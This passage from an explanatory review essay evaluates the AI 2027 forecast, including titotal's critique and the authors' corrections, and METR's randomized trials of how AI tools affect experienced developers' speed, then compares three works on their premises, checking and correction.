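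After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. So none of them thought it more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by publication. He kept the story's dates because rewriting it would have taken a long time, and he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. A footnote explained this, but readers are more likely to remember the date in the title.

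#### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Its most serious objection was to the accelerating curve. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028 from any starting point, even for an AI that in March 2025 could only do tasks lasting a few nanoseconds.

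Titotal also found a bug. If AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the authors meant the figure halfway to the superhuman coder to be 1.87, but their code gave 3.06. The model therefore overestimated how much AI would speed up its own development.

Other objections were about presentation. The documentation described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had typed in. A graph that members of the team shared as AI 2027's prediction had not come from the model. Titotal then drew several curves that roughly fitted METR's eleven data points. Some reached a superhuman coder within a year, others took ten years, and one never reached it.

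The authors replied in a comment and later at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted several of the errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The bug alone had brought the date forward by about nine months. Together, the corrections moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

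But the authors defended the accelerating curve, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. This is a good argument about what would happen if such an AI arrived, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate, and the dates depend on both.

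They also argued that the only alternative to a flawed model is "vibes". Titotal thought people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should look for plans that work under great uncertainty. The authors agreed about the plans but pointed out that a student deciding whether to start law school is already betting on how soon AI will arrive. Both sides have a point. Publishing the model let a stranger find a nine-month error, which nobody could have found in a hunch. But the model also made the hunches behind it look more like measurements than they were. A disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" appeared only in December 2025, eight months after publication.

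#### Where the forecast stands

The group then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old version had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. It also used a new milestone, the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Within months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

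In mid-2026 the forecasts became slightly earlier still, and the group switched its preferred method to extending the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo thought that AI made them about twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the growth would take 44 months and the date would be early 2030.

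The authors also graded their story. They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They thought the chapter on coding in early 2026 was close to what happened. They admitted that the story was wrong to predict that China would merge its AI companies' work into one national project by mid-2026, and that they had greatly overestimated how many Americans would name AI as a top concern. At three-quarters of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

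Few forecasters mark their own work in public, and these authors reported failures as well as successes, though they chose the measures themselves. The final test will be harder to mark. In December 2026 the superhuman coder is not yet due, and outsiders may not recognise it when it comes, because they can't see what a company could do with 5% of its computers. They also can't observe whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI unless it has to choose.

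AI 2027 is useful as a detailed picture of how fast progress might go, with dated steps that people can check. It is a poor source for the year, because the same group's best estimates have ranged from 2028 to 2032 within two years, and its confidence intervals were always much wider than that.

### An experiment: developers with and without AI

Kokotajlo's figure of 1.04 comes from METR, which had tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tools available from February to June 2025 helped experienced programmers finish real work sooner. Unlike the other two questions, this one could be answered by measurement.

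METR takes no money from AI companies. The paper's acknowledgements name 26 reviewers but, surprisingly for such a thorough paper, no funder. Several of the reviewers worked at METR, and one was Lifland. Jurkovic, who wrote the AI 2027 model with him, was then a part-time intern at METR. The scenario and the experiment therefore come from overlapping groups of people, so METR's measurements and AI 2027's use of them are not two independent sources. The overlap didn't produce agreement in this case, as Lifland expected coding to be automated soon but helped review a study in which AI slowed coding down.

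The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they knew well and had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, mostly while recording their screens. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

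Describing the tasks before the coin toss let METR measure how long a fixed piece of work took. Many earlier studies instead counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR had also asked for forecasts from 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine learning specialists, who predicted a 38% cut.

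The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the evidence for a slowdown was real but not overwhelming. A simple comparison of average times gave a 34% slowdown, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, and the size of the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. The evidence was unclear for ten explanations and went against six.

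Critics pointed out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The paper reports a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A reply from METR's side, which the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog, added that developers with a great deal of AI experience might get worse at working without it. AI would then seem more helpful only because their unaided work had declined. The reply conceded that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the study could not measure those.

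The authors warned that the result applied to experienced people working on big, familiar projects, and that better models might soon reverse it. Many people still quoted the result as a general fact about AI.

#### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

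| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new results rules out an effect of zero. METR also warned readers not to rely on them, because the most enthusiastic users of AI had stopped taking part. Some developers refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the study so that the coin toss couldn't make them do those tasks without AI. One left out any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

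Missing tasks of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose that AI saves 4% of the time on two-thirds of a developer's tasks and 50% on the rest. If she keeps the second kind out of the study, the researchers will measure 4%, but the average saving on equally long tasks is

(2 × 4% + 50%) ÷ 3 ≈ 19%.

METR released the data, so other people could try out such assumptions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and reaches 20% with deliberately generous guesses about who and what was missing. The paper explores the problem, and its author says the figures are not a best guess.

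METR was less cautious when it summarised its work for a wider audience. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration". In the detailed account, METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, and it based its conclusion that a change had occurred partly on conversations with developers. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the summary would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

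#### Newer evidence

Later studies mostly no longer compare the same people with and without AI. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey whose respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. They said it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown in a different group. That trial is the best reason to doubt the survey, because it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI has helped or hurt them. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

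Records of what programmers produce avoid this problem but have others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more. But the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output, so a team that writes code much faster may not deliver working software much faster.

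The same review says that METR's follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". In fact, the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster, which is the most interesting result in METR's short report.

METR's trial is still good evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025. It provides very little evidence about how AI affects programmers in December 2026, when the leading laboratories use it to write most of their code. Its finding that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them has held up better, because nobody has yet shown that people have become good at judging this.

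### Side by side

The three works are useful for different purposes. A donor who believes that extinction is likely can use Thorstad's formulas to find out what else she has to believe for preventing it to be the most important cause. Someone planning for rapid AI progress can use AI 2027 to decide what to watch for, but should take the date from the authors' latest update, with its full range. An employer can use METR's method to test whether today's tools help his own staff, which would be more informative than quoting the 19%.

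| | Philosophy paper | AI 2027 | Developer trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated premises | Strong. The formulas contain every assumption, but a footnote sets AI aside. | Mixed. The inputs and code are public, but many inputs are guesses and the clearest warning came late. | Strong. The paper describes the design in detail and examines 21 possible explanations. |
| Outside checking | Strong. Referees read it, and anyone can redo the proofs. | Weak before publication, strong afterwards. | Strong. It names its reviewers and the data are public, but it names no funder. |
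| Exposure to failure | Mixed. An error in the algebra would show, but nobody can test the claims about later centuries. | Mixed. It has many dated predictions, but outsiders may be unable to recognise the main event. | Strong. The result could have gone either way, and it contradicted nearly everyone's forecast. |
| Correction | Little to judge. The draft has one harmless slip, and the replies dispute its assumptions. | Strong. The authors paid critics, published their errors and moved their dates in both directions. | Strong. METR repeated the trial, reported a different result and explained why the new figures were unreliable. |
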